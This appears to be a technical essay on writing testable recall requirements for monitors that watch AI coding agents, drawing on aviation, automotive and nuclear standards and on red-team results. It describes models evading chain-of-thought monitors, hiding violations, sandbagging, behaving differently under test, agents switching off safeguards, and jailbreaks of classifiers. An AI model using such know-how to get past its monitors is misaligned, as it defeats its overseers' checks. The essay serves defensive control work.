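The evaluators repeat each test with a monitor that sees only the written reasoning, one that sees only the actions and outputs, and one that sees everything. They summarise the results as g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag.

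Although this score is useful for comparing models, it can't replace recall at a low false-positive rate. A monitor with 95% recall at a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.903, slightly higher than the invented company's monitor, which scores 0.899 with 90% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. But under the logistic model, the first monitor would catch only about 27% of attacks within the company's audit budget.

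OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ordinary tests, which didn't encourage the model to hide anything, Astra scored lower at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the reasoning, and generally lower when it saw everything. OpenAI attributes most of the reasoning-only gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence the monitor needs. That gap narrowed at greater lengths but remained in a few tests.

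Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but only some of the gain was a real improvement. Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In one test, however, it scored higher because it was worse at hiding a violation, though no less inclined to hide it.

In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both Sol, the same model, and Astra, a stronger one. Part of the decrease in recall may therefore come from the capability gap instead of from anything Astra left out. The distinction hardly matters to a developer that plans to monitor Astra with an older model, since recall falls either way.

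OpenAI also tested Astra with instructions to evade monitoring, and found that it did so better than Sol. OpenAI cautions that its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. These caveats concern how likely an attack is, but a detection requirement assumes that an attack is happening, so the tests with instructions to evade are the relevant ones here.

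Ordinary monitorability scores can't replace tests against a model that disguises its attacks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive method in which a model grades written reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. The paper states that this measures default behaviour and doesn't account for a model that behaves strategically. It also advises against training models to score well, because the score would then stop measuring monitorability.

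### Planning for a model that does not exist yet

The company will want to keep its monitor when it upgrades its agents, but it can't test the monitor against next year's model. It can test against the strongest attacker available today and limit its claims to that attacker. The resulting figure is the easiest to defend because it rests entirely on measurement. But it goes out of date with the next model, and it is too high from the start if the attacker held back in the test.

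The second option is to add a margin. The IAEA allows authorities to assume a more capable adversary than current intelligence supports, so that protection keeps working as the threat develops. It notes that this can save money at new facilities, because later upgrades are expensive. A monitor is easier to replace than a wall, but a margin would still protect the company from the time a stronger model arrives until the next test.

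Nobody knows how large the margin should be, because nobody knows how much harder the next model's attacks will be to detect. If its disguise cuts the odds of detection tenfold, the monitor needs 98.9% recall today to have 90% then. Simulating a wider capability gap by testing a weaker monitor against today's attacker could mislead the company. In Backdoor Code, strengthening the adversary made a large difference, but weakening the overseer made little.

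The third option is to let the requirement expire when the monitored model passes a stated capability level. This avoids predicting anything, and it forces a new test when the old evidence stops applying. But it puts the test just before a release, when the pressure to skip it is greatest. A model that underperforms on purpose could also stay below the stated level and avoid triggering the test, so the company could also retest for any model trained with substantially more computing power.

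Besides capability, another sensible trigger is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes, estimated that Astra could solve maths problems of about 31 minutes' length this way, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the less a monitor gains from reading what it does write. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared Astra's architecture would become normal and that other companies would take it further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque to people. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. It has also said it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit, which it didn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment carries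 over to new situations.

Expiry is the best of the three options because it alone doesn't depend on a guess about the next model. The company would still test against the strongest attacker it has and add a modest margin for improvements too small to trigger a new test. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat about every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an event that changes the threat. For AI agents, the arrival of a new model is such an event, and it may happen several times within that period.

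The invented company's specification might cover the named coding agent and any model that scores at most five percentage points higher than that agent on a fixed set of programming tasks and no lower on monitorability. The company would run any other model without access to production systems until it had tested the monitor against that model.

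## Writing the requirement so that it can be tested

The invented company now has a target for interception, a limit on false alarms and a description of the attacker. It still has to combine them into a requirement that someone outside the team could test and that a weak monitor would fail. Aviation engineers face a similar task in tool qualification, where they gather evidence that software is dependable enough to replace a manual check.

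### How aviation qualifies a checking tool

The aviation standard for this work is DO-330. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the committee that wrote the standard wanted engineers to use automated tools if they could show that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. That benchmark would be far too easy for a monitor, because reviewers who read 200 random runs a day would find only 0.1% of attacks.

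Under DO-330, the users of a tool write operational requirements, which describe the job they need done, and the developers turn these into detailed requirements for the software. The users only have to cover the functions they rely on, but the developers have to describe everything the tool does. FAS, a joint forum of aviation software specialists, advises that the standard's objective for operational requirements applies in full, so they must be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent".

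For a monitor, "flag runs in which an agent switches off a safeguard" is an operational requirement, while "score suspicion from 1 to 10" is a detail of one design. If the company specifies only the scoring method, it has to write a new requirement when it replaces the monitor, even though its needs haven't changed.

The standard also separates verification, which compares the tool with its written requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements and the tool meet the users' actual needs. In Pothon's description of validation, users first review the operational requirements for completeness and relevance, and then run the tool in its operational environment, meaning the systems and settings where it will be used. Suppose a monitor passes every test on transcripts of 100 steps, but many of the company's runs have 1,000 steps and the logging system drops everything after step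 500. One staged attack through the real logging system could reveal this problem, which tests on prepared transcripts would miss.

The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on what its errors could let through. Tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A tool that writes part of an aircraft's most critical software could insert an error, so it needs TQL-1. A tool that only checks software can at worst miss an existing error, so it usually needs TQL-5. The level rises to TQL-4 if engineers working on highly critical software also use the tool's results to justify skipping another check.

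This last rule also applies well to monitors. If the company uses its monitor only to choose which runs to read, a miss leaves it no worse off than before. If it also stops reviewing its agents' code by hand, or gives the agents wider permissions because a monitor is watching, a miss can do much more harm, and the company should demand stronger evidence. If it trains its agents on the monitor's scores, the monitor also helps shape the agents it checks.

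### Tool impact and error detection in cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, takes more account of the process around the tool. Engineers first judge whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If it could, they judge how confident they are that something else in their process would prevent or catch the tool's mistake. High confidence puts the tool on the lowest of three levels, where it needs no qualification. Medium confidence puts it on the middle level and low confidence on the highest, and both of these levels require qualification. How safety-critical the product is affects only which qualification methods the standard recommends.

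A monitor has an impact because it can leave an attack undetected. A reviewer will usually recognise a false alarm, but nobody is shown an attack that the monitor misses. The company therefore has to put the monitor at the most demanding level unless another check would catch the attacks it misses. Comparing network logs daily with a list of approved destinations might justify a lower level for attacks that copy files out of the company, but not for attacks that corrupt research.

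LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, lists four ways to qualify a tool: reviewing its development process, developing it to a safety standard, testing it, and citing its record in use. LDRA calls testing the most thorough. It has a commercial interest in that view, but the view is probably right for monitors. Reviewing how a company trained a neural network reveals little about which attacks the network will miss, although a similar review of a conventional program can uncover likely faults.

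### The checked object can adapt

Tool qualification assumes that the errors a tool looks for don't depend on the tool. If a program that searches source code for a certain bug finds 95% of cases this year, it will probably do about as well next year, because programmers don't write bugs to get past it. A scheming model, however, might design its attacks to get past the monitor.

The monitored model can also adapt without scheming. If a company abandons every training run in which its monitor flags misbehaviour, the models it keeps will either behave well or misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The monitor's measured recall on the old staged attacks could stay at 90% throughout.

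In its post on measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. It also found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised its researchers, who might have expected models to behave better under observation. A company therefore can't correct for test recognition just by subtracting a few points from its results, because it may not know whether the tests overstate or understate how well the model behaves.

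In aviation, a change to a tool or its operational environment is a reason to requalify the tool. A change to the monitored model must likewise be a reason to requalify a monitor, even if the monitor itself has not changed.

### A precedent from nuclear security

Physical security has long used detectors against deliberate intruders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) gives guidance on alarms around nuclear sites, under regulations that presume determined and knowledgeable adversaries. Its design goal is a 90% probability, with 95% confidence, of detecting anyone who weighs at least 35 kilograms and runs, walks, crawls, jumps or rolls across the perimeter. Each zone of the fence should produce at most one false alarm (with no apparent cause) and one nuisance alarm (with a harmless cause, such as an animal) per day.

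The 90% is the share of intruders the alarm must detect. A confidence level of 95% means that an alarm that falls short of this would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Without a confidence level, a site could test an alarm ten times, detect nine intruders and claim 90% detection. But an alarm that catches only 80% of intruders would do at least that well about 38% of the time.

To test a segment of fence, the site finds its most vulnerable spot and the ways of crossing most likely to succeed there. Staff then make 30 attempts, and the alarm has to detect them all. If it misses one and nobody can find a fault, they may make ten more attempts and accept 39 detections out of 40. The guidance also accepts 48 out of 50. It gives these three results as equivalent, but the binomial distribution shows that they aren't:

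| Attempts | Misses allowed | Chance that an alarm with exactly 90% detection passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0 | 4.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 8.0% |
| 50 | 2 | 11.2% |

Only the first row gives 95% confidence. If staff extend the test each time the alarm narrowly fails, a 90% alarm passes at some stage about 14% of the time, so the confidence is closer to 86%. A company that wants 95% has to set the number of staged attacks before testing starts, or use a statistical method designed for tests that may be extended.

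The strict version is hard to pass. Even an alarm that detects 99% of intruders misses at least one of 30 about a quarter of the time. A monitor therefore needs true recall well above its requirement to have a good chance of passing.

The guidance recommends a full performance test at least every six months, and again after repairs or any period out of service. One alternative is to spread the attempts over a year, with one serious attempt a week on each segment. The regulator's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* later judged the 1997 guidance technically out of date, partly because it didn't cover newer technology. In 2023 the commission issued a draft revision to clarify how sites should test. The form of the requirement is still a good model for an AI company, although the old sensors matter little to one. The one large exception is that the strongest coding agent may change every few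 months, whereas a crawling person is much the same intruder as in 1997.

### The fields of a complete clause

Suppose the invented company starts with the clause "The monitor shall detect misaligned actions with high recall." No test result could show that a monitor had failed to meet this requirement. A monitor with 95% recall at a 5% false-positive rate could meet it, although it would flag fifty times more runs than reviewers can read. A monitor that catches nearly every deletion but almost no sabotaged research could also meet it.

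The company needs a separate clause for each harm, because the tolerable risk and the time available to respond differ. The clause below covers agents that switch off safeguards. The company has decided that it must intercept at least 80% of these attacks, which requires a recall of about 89% after allowing for gaps in coverage, review and response.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harms in scope | An agent disables, weakens or bypasses a security safeguard without authorisation |
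| Covered traffic | All coding runs, up to 200,000 a day |
| Inputs available | Every command, file change and network request, and the agent's written reasoning, with nothing cut off |
| Attacker specification | The named coding agent, which knows the monitor's instructions but not its threshold, with one attempt per agent and up to 20 agents |
| Recall | At least 89% of attacks, counted by run, for the permitted strategy that the monitor catches least often |
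| False-positive limit | At most 0.1% of harmless runs, shared with the clauses for other harms |
| Time to alert | A reviewer has the alert within 30 minutes of the first unauthorised change, and a later alert counts as a miss |
| Confidence level | 95% for the recall and 95% for the false-positive limit |
| Behaviour when the monitor fails | If no valid score arrives within five minutes, the run pauses |
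| Events that void the result | A change to the monitor, its inputs or its threshold; a monitored model outside the specification; new tools or permissions; traffic above the limit; signs that agents have seen the staged attacks |

The limit in the false-positive field is shared across all the clauses because the same reviewers check the flags from each one. If three harms each had their own 0.1% limit, reviewers could receive 600 flags a day but have time for only 200.

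A monitor with good recall can still fail the requirement because of the time limit. If all five reviewers work the same eight hours, an attack at a random time has about a two-in-three chance of arriving when nobody is there, and most of those alerts would reach a reviewer too late to count. The company would have to spread its reviewers over the whole day or pay for an on-call rota. It should also leave this delay out of the response factor in the interception formula. Deletions take seconds, so the clause has to require the monitor to block them.

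People most often forget to specify what happens when the monitor fails. Under DO-330, developers list a tool's failure modes and define its response to each, to prevent wrong outputs. The dangerous case is when a monitor times out or refuses to read a disturbing transcript, and the surrounding software records the missing score as zero, which looks the same as a harmless run. A tester can check for this by cutting the connection to the monitor partway through a staged attack. A rule that pauses runs when the monitor fails is disruptive, since the company starts about 8,300 runs an hour, and engineers under pressure will want to switch it off. The clause should therefore also name who may do so.

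The company's existing evidence doesn't meet the clause. Its testers staged 200 attacks of this kind and the monitor flagged 180, or 90%, which is above the required 89%. But at 95% confidence, 180 detections only show that recall is at least about 86%. To show 89%, the monitor would have needed to flag 186. The 90% is also an average over the strategies the testers used, whereas the clause concerns the strategy the monitor catches least often.

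### What developers have published

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should need structured safety documentation before it continues any such run with a frontier model. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend live monitoring "with high recall" and alerts that reach an on-call person and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The newspaper gives no figure for "high recall", the clause that the invented company has just had to replace. The guidelines don't apply to models in internal or external use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration it is working towards, so it would be unfair to read the guidelines as a finished specification.

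Its later publications come closer to filling in some of the other fields. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes safeguards from training to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that these safeguards include monitoring of most internal and external uses, and of all internal uses that involve tools. An outsider can learn very little from "most", but "all" is testable even without a percentage, because a single unmonitored run would break the commitment.

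*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI can use to halt research jobs. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an instruction to stop the job. This figure doesn't include the time a monitor needs to notice the problem. If noticing takes 30 minutes, it accounts for nearly all of the delay.

OpenAI has also specified that if Control Room itself goes down, it refuses all requests for model output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this rule first covered research on frontier models and that OpenAI was extending it to the rest. The rule protects against the loss of the off switch, but a separate clause has to cover whether a job also stops when its monitor stops reporting.

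The published numbers are for the parts of the system that are easiest to measure. A company can time a shutdown, but a recall figure depends on an attacker specification, a threshold and a set of staged attacks, and critics can dispute all three. Publishing exact thresholds could also help an attacker, which is a reason to withhold some entries from the public, though not from an independent assessor.

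The wider industry has a more basic gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria call for pairs of thresholds, so that when a measure of risk passes one stated level, a measure of how well the safeguards work has to pass another. A recall requirement would be a threshold of the second type.

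To set such a threshold, a company first has to decide how much risk it will accept, and every company scored below 25% on defining this. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, so nobody can derive a required recall from them. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so companies have less to copy from each other in this area. The scores cover what companies had written down by 2025, and some may do better in practice.

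### When the required recall is out of reach

Suppose the company had kept its stricter target of intercepting 90% of attacks, which requires 99.7% recall. If its monitor's scores follow the logistic model with b = 1, it would have to accept a false-positive rate of about 3.6%, or 7,100 flags a day. At 12 minutes per flag, the company would need nearly 180 reviewers instead of five.

The company can afford more review only if it also improves the quality of that review. If a second reader helped it uphold 99% of correct flags, the required recall would fall to 95.6%. The monitor could then reach its target with about 480 flags a day, which would take 12 reviewers plus the second reader's time. The company should measure recall at the new threshold before it hires anyone.

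Narrowing the scope can work even better, provided the company restricts what agents can do, because removing a harm from the clause doesn't prevent it. If the company limits permission to change safeguards to 5,000 runs a day and uses all 200 reviews on those runs, it can flag 4% of them, and recall reaches 99.7% under the same model. The company would need other reviewers for other harms, and access controls that stop an agent from regaining the permission.

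Another safeguard can also make up the difference. With 90% recall, the company intercepts 81% of attacks, so a second safeguard would have to stop a little under half of the remaining 19%, which may be the hardest attacks to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises sites whose alarm falls short to add one that senses intruders in a different way, because an intruder then has to defeat both methods at once. By that logic, requiring two people to approve any change to a safeguard would be a better addition than a second monitor built on a similar model.

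If none of this is practical, the company can make a weaker claim. With its current evidence of 86% recall, it could claim to intercept about 77% of attacks of this kind, if its other three factors are accurate. Under DO-330, according to Pothon, engineers who lack the evidence to qualify a tool at TQL-4 may still use it at TQL-5, but they can no longer use its results to justify skipping other checks. Similarly, the company can keep the monitor running while it restores the manual code review or withdraws the permissions it granted because of the monitor.

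The people responsible for the company's risk should approve the weaker claim, because the team that built the monitor has an interest in passing. They should approve it before the next test, which needs new attacks. If, after seeing the results, the team can lower the required recall or drop an attack strategy that the monitor handles badly, the team can always make the monitor pass.

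## Using red-team evaluations as validation evidence

The invented company's clause for agents that switch off safeguards requires at least 89% recall against the permitted strategy the monitor catches least often. To find that strategy, the company needs a red-team evaluation, in which people or models play the attacker and try to get harmful runs past the monitor. A careless evaluation can make a weak monitor look good, and the company must take most precautions against this before the first attack.

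### Running the trial

Before the trial, the company records the monitor's exact model, instructions, threshold, filters and logging software, and it changes none of them until the trial ends. If an engineer fixes a blind spot halfway through, the attacks before and after the fix test two different monitors, and combining the results doesn't measure the recall of either one.

The company then writes down the pass criterion: how many attacks it will stage with each strategy, how many the monitor must flag, how soon, and how to treat attacks that go wrong. The choice of criterion can decide the result. In early 2025 Anthropic asked testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. This goal disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Anthropic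 reasoned that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps. That reasoning doesn't apply to the company's clause, and the company should count every miss, because a single unflagged run can switch off a safeguard.

The red team then gets everything the attacker specification grants, including the named coding agent and the monitor's instructions, along with a stated budget of hours and computing. It first tries whatever strategies it likes against a copy of the monitor and nominates the ones that seem to work best. For scoring, the agent carries out fresh attacks with each nominated strategy, because some will have looked promising only by chance.

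Each attack has to be capable of causing the harm. The company can run it in an isolated copy of its systems, with nothing blocking it, and check that it really switches off the safeguard it targets. Many attacks may fail this check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a random tenth of the testers' prompts, only about 16% produced a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards, probably because the testers had reworded many questions until they were no longer harmful. With the model's safety training and the filters in place, 0.5% did, which is about 3% of the rate without safeguards. It would be wrong to say that the safeguards stopped the other 99.5% of attacks, because most of the prompts produced no harmful answer even without them.

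Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes a benchmark in which agents pursue a harmful side task during ordinary work. Its comparison of monitors includes only attacks that completed the side task. The company validating a monitor should likewise base its main recall figure on successful attacks, but also report how often the monitor flags failed attempts, because they still show that the agent tried to cause harm.

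For every attack, the company needs a harmless run of the same task by the same agent. In some of these runs, the agent should change safeguards with permission. If the monitor flags 180 of 200 attacks but also 120 of the 200 matching harmless runs, it is reacting largely to the subject of the work. The company shouldn't compare this 60% false positive rate with its 0.1% limit, because the limit applies to a random sample of ordinary traffic and the matching runs are designed to look unusually suspicious.

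Scoring should be blind. Reviewers who know a trial is under way will probably read more carefully than usual, so the company should mix staged runs, unlabelled, in with the real flags they review. The people who decide whether an attack worked shouldn't know whether the monitor caught it, or they may be tempted to call an embarrassing miss invalid. The company should take the correct labels from how it created each run, since people are poor at recognising attacks by reading. Scale AI's human annotators spent an average of 103 minutes per transcript and reached an AUROC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

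Finally, the company reports every attempt. Suppose the agent starts 260 attacks with one of the nominated strategies:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---:|
| The agent refused or gave up | 18 |
| The attack ran, but the safeguard stayed on | 42 |
| The safeguard went off, and a reviewer had the alert within 30 minutes | 171 |
| The safeguard went off, and the alert came later | 9 |
| The safeguard went off, and no alert came | 20 |
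| Total | 260 |

The clause counts late alerts as misses, so recall is 171 out of 200, or 85.5%, and the monitor fails. Recall would be 90% if the company counted late alerts as catches, or 89.5% if it left them out. A reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell how the company had treated late alerts.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The company can estimate its false-positive rate from a random sample of harmless runs, but it can't sample attack strategies in the same way because nobody has a list of everything an attacker could try. The red team searches for strategies that work and stops when its time runs out.

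Let S be all the strategies that the attacker specification permits, T the ones the red team tried, and R(s), as before, the recall against strategy s. Then

min R(s) over T ≥ min R(s) over S,

because T is only part of S. Apart from chance errors in measurement, the lowest recall the red team finds is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case recall. A better red team can lower this bound but can't raise it.

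The requirement calls for a lower bound on recall across all permitted strategies. A trial can show that a monitor fails, since one permitted strategy with 60% recall is enough, but it can't show that the monitor passes against every permitted strategy. If the lowest recall found is 93%, the true minimum could be 92% or 39%. Staging more attacks with each strategy narrows the confidence intervals for those strategies but provides no information about untried ones.

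*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version of Anthropic's filters and found no jailbreak that produced detailed enough answers to all the target questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The system was the same, so the difference came from the red team. If a red-team report lists no failures and doesn't describe who searched and how hard, it is open to the objection by Feakins and colleagues that a system isn't safe just because its developer found nothing wrong.

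### What makes the bound informative

The bound is informative if the red team had clear advantages over the attacker it stood in for. Suppose the company's red team can try a thousand times and sees the monitor's score after every attempt, while a real agent gets one attempt and never sees the score. If the red team can't get recall below 93%, the agent probably can't either, unless it is much more capable. Extra information doesn't fully make up for less ability, because a tester who can't invent a subtle way to weaken a safeguard won't learn one from watching scores. The team should therefore include people who know the company's systems well.

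The company should also record how the lowest recall fell as the search went on:

| Hours of searching | Strategies tried | Lowest recall found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 12 | 97% |
| 100 | 21 | 94% |
| 200 | 37 | 91% |
| 400 | 60 | 90% |

The last 200 hours of red-teaming lowered recall by only one point, which suggests that this team would gain little from more time. If recall had still been falling by three points with each doubling of the hours, the final figure would mostly reflect how much time the team had.

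A second team working independently provides another check. Suppose the first team finds 12 strategies that noticeably lower recall, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's strategies, so its 10 are probably about half of all such strategies, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The true number of missing strategies is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones.

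The red team also has to want to succeed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that testers may hold back if they own shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a release, or if they get bored. The paper proposes paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for beating the safeguards, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. It also proposes a public bounty programme, partly because a more varied group will explore more strategies.

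### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Developers have more experience testing safeguards against human misusers than testing monitors against scheming models. In the first large test of Anthropic's filters, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the answers had to match that model's detail, the most successful tester got answers to six questions across all their reports.

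Some of the best reports exploited the grader. Testers submitted very long answers that earned points through volume, or reworded questions until the answers were largely harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was weaker than the filters.

The tested system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. But the bounty participants had attacked the earlier version, so the results didn't show that one system could both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse harmless requests. Evaluators must likewise measure a monitor's recall and false-positive rate on the same frozen version.

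In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A developer that had stopped on the fifth day might have concluded that further searching was pointless. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have contributed to the later successes.

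Participants had some advantages that a real misuser would lack. They got quick feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to attacks. But the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question, so Anthropic had to check whether this had unfairly stopped anyone.

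A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier generation = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
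| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, and they found no universal jailbreak. This time the refusal rate and the red-team result were measured on the same system.

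The improvement in cost is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the earlier generation's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the bounty rules changed. Still, recording vulnerabilities per query and hours per discovery is far more useful than reporting only that testers found no universal jailbreak, and a company testing a monitor can easily record both.

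### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

A company can't tell from the number of testing hours whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could connect the two for an AI assistant that might help a novice cause large-scale harm. They build on the steps in UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

Experts write a representative set of harmful requests and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Each tester tries to get the requests answered, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer measures some safeguards separately. For example, actually banning testers would leave them little time for attacking, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team finds out how large that penalty should be by trying to get around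 bans.

The next step is to estimate how much this delay reduces a misuser's chance of success. Let p_pre(t) be the chance of success after time t with an unguarded model, Q the number of requests the misuser makes a day, and E(r) the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The misuser makes the same progress as without safeguards but takes E(r) longer. Suppose a project needs 90 answers at three a day, so it takes 30 days with an unguarded model, and the red team's curves suggest that evading the safeguards would take another 60. A misuser has a 20% chance of success with all 90 answers and none without them. If half of all misusers persist for 30 days but only a tenth persist for 90, ten attempts a year lead to one expected success without safeguards and 0.2 with them. The developer multiplies the expected successes by the damage each would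 cause, subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and compares the result with the risk it can tolerate.

The red team keeps working after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimated risk rises towards the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

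They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious estimates could raise needless alarms. They also expect the method to work poorly for harms that need only a few requests, since the developer would have no time to react.

### How a scheming model differs from a misuser

A person trying to misuse a model may give up if evading the safeguards takes too long. A model can do a lot of planning in an hour and may keep trying indefinitely, so hours of effort are a poor measure of what would deter it. It is mainly constrained by the number of attempts it can make, because each one risks a flag that ends its access. The risk estimate for a monitor should therefore start from recall per attempt. With 85.5% recall, the company intercepts about 77% of attacks if coverage, review and response stay as before. If the company withdraws the model after the first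 interception and failures to intercept are independent, about 0.3 attacks succeed on average before then.

A developer can hire testers who are clearly better at jailbreaking than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Finding people who are better at subtle sabotage than the strongest coding agent is much harder, and this will get harder as agents improve. The novice may also need months to cause harm after someone finds a jailbreak, which gives the developer time to patch the safeguard, whereas an agent can do its damage during the run that gets past the monitor.

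Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. One of their reasons is that a misaligned model would probably have no goal that involves helping novices cause large-scale harm. But a scheming model that attacks for its own purposes has a reason to behave differently during a test, so this assumption needs separate evidence when the attacker is the model.

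### Attacks that are too easy to recognise

Staged attacks often contain clues that a real attack would lack. The files may have invented names, the passwords may be obvious placeholders, or the transcript may include the instruction that told the agent to attack. A monitor can then score well by detecting these clues instead of the attack. The company can check for this by training a simple classifier, using only features such as word counts and run length, to separate the attacks from their matching harmless runs. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets differ in ways that have nothing to do with the attack. The company can also delete the harmful steps from the attack transcripts and run the monitor on them again. If the monitor still flags most of them, it probably isn't relying on the harmful act.

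The company can fix this by building attacks inside copies of real projects, with real logs and tools, and removing the test instructions from whatever the monitor reads. It should then repeat both checks.

### Tuning on the test set

Engineers who see which attacks the monitor missed will want to rewrite its instructions. Suppose they test 20 versions of the instructions on the same 200 attacks, and every version has a true detection rate of 85%. If the chance errors in their scores are independent, the best version will score about 90%, enough to pass an 89% requirement that it doesn't meet.

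When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set, so the reported success rates may be slightly too favourable. This probably made little difference for their best combination, where equal weights did almost as well. They split their data more carefully, evaluating classifiers only on attacks from testers whose work had never gone into training. A random split would have put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and evaluation data. Sharma and colleagues similarly held back 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the data augmentation they used in training.

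The company should keep one set of attacks for development and a separate set for the final trial, written by different people using different strategies. Once the company's engineers have looked at the final set, it becomes development data, and the next trial needs new attacks.

### Red teams that are too weak

A red team may find nothing because the monitor is good or because the team is bad. The company can tell which by giving the team a copy of the monitor with a deliberate blind spot, such as ignoring changes to a certain kind of configuration file, without telling the team about it. A team that fails to find the gap in the usual time is probably missing real gaps as well. With ten planted gaps of varying difficulty, the company would also learn which kinds the team tends to miss, and could hire people with the missing skills.

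Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically develop new ways past defences that used to work, so a fixed collection of old attacks is a weak test on its own. The way testers are paid can also weaken a test. Sharma and colleagues paid testers as soon as they extracted half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and they concede that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. When testers attack a monitor, their bonus should keep growing as the monitor's measured recall falls.

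### A model that underperforms as the attacker

The best attacker for the trial is usually the monitored model itself, but the company can't assume it will attack effectively. It may lack the skill. In Scale AI's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, completed both tasks undetected only 27% of the time, and the tested models' attempts failed largely because of execution mistakes. The model may also refuse, since developers train models not to do harm. Most worrying, it may deliberately hold back to make the monitor look better than it is. GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research, which makes this a real concern even without evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

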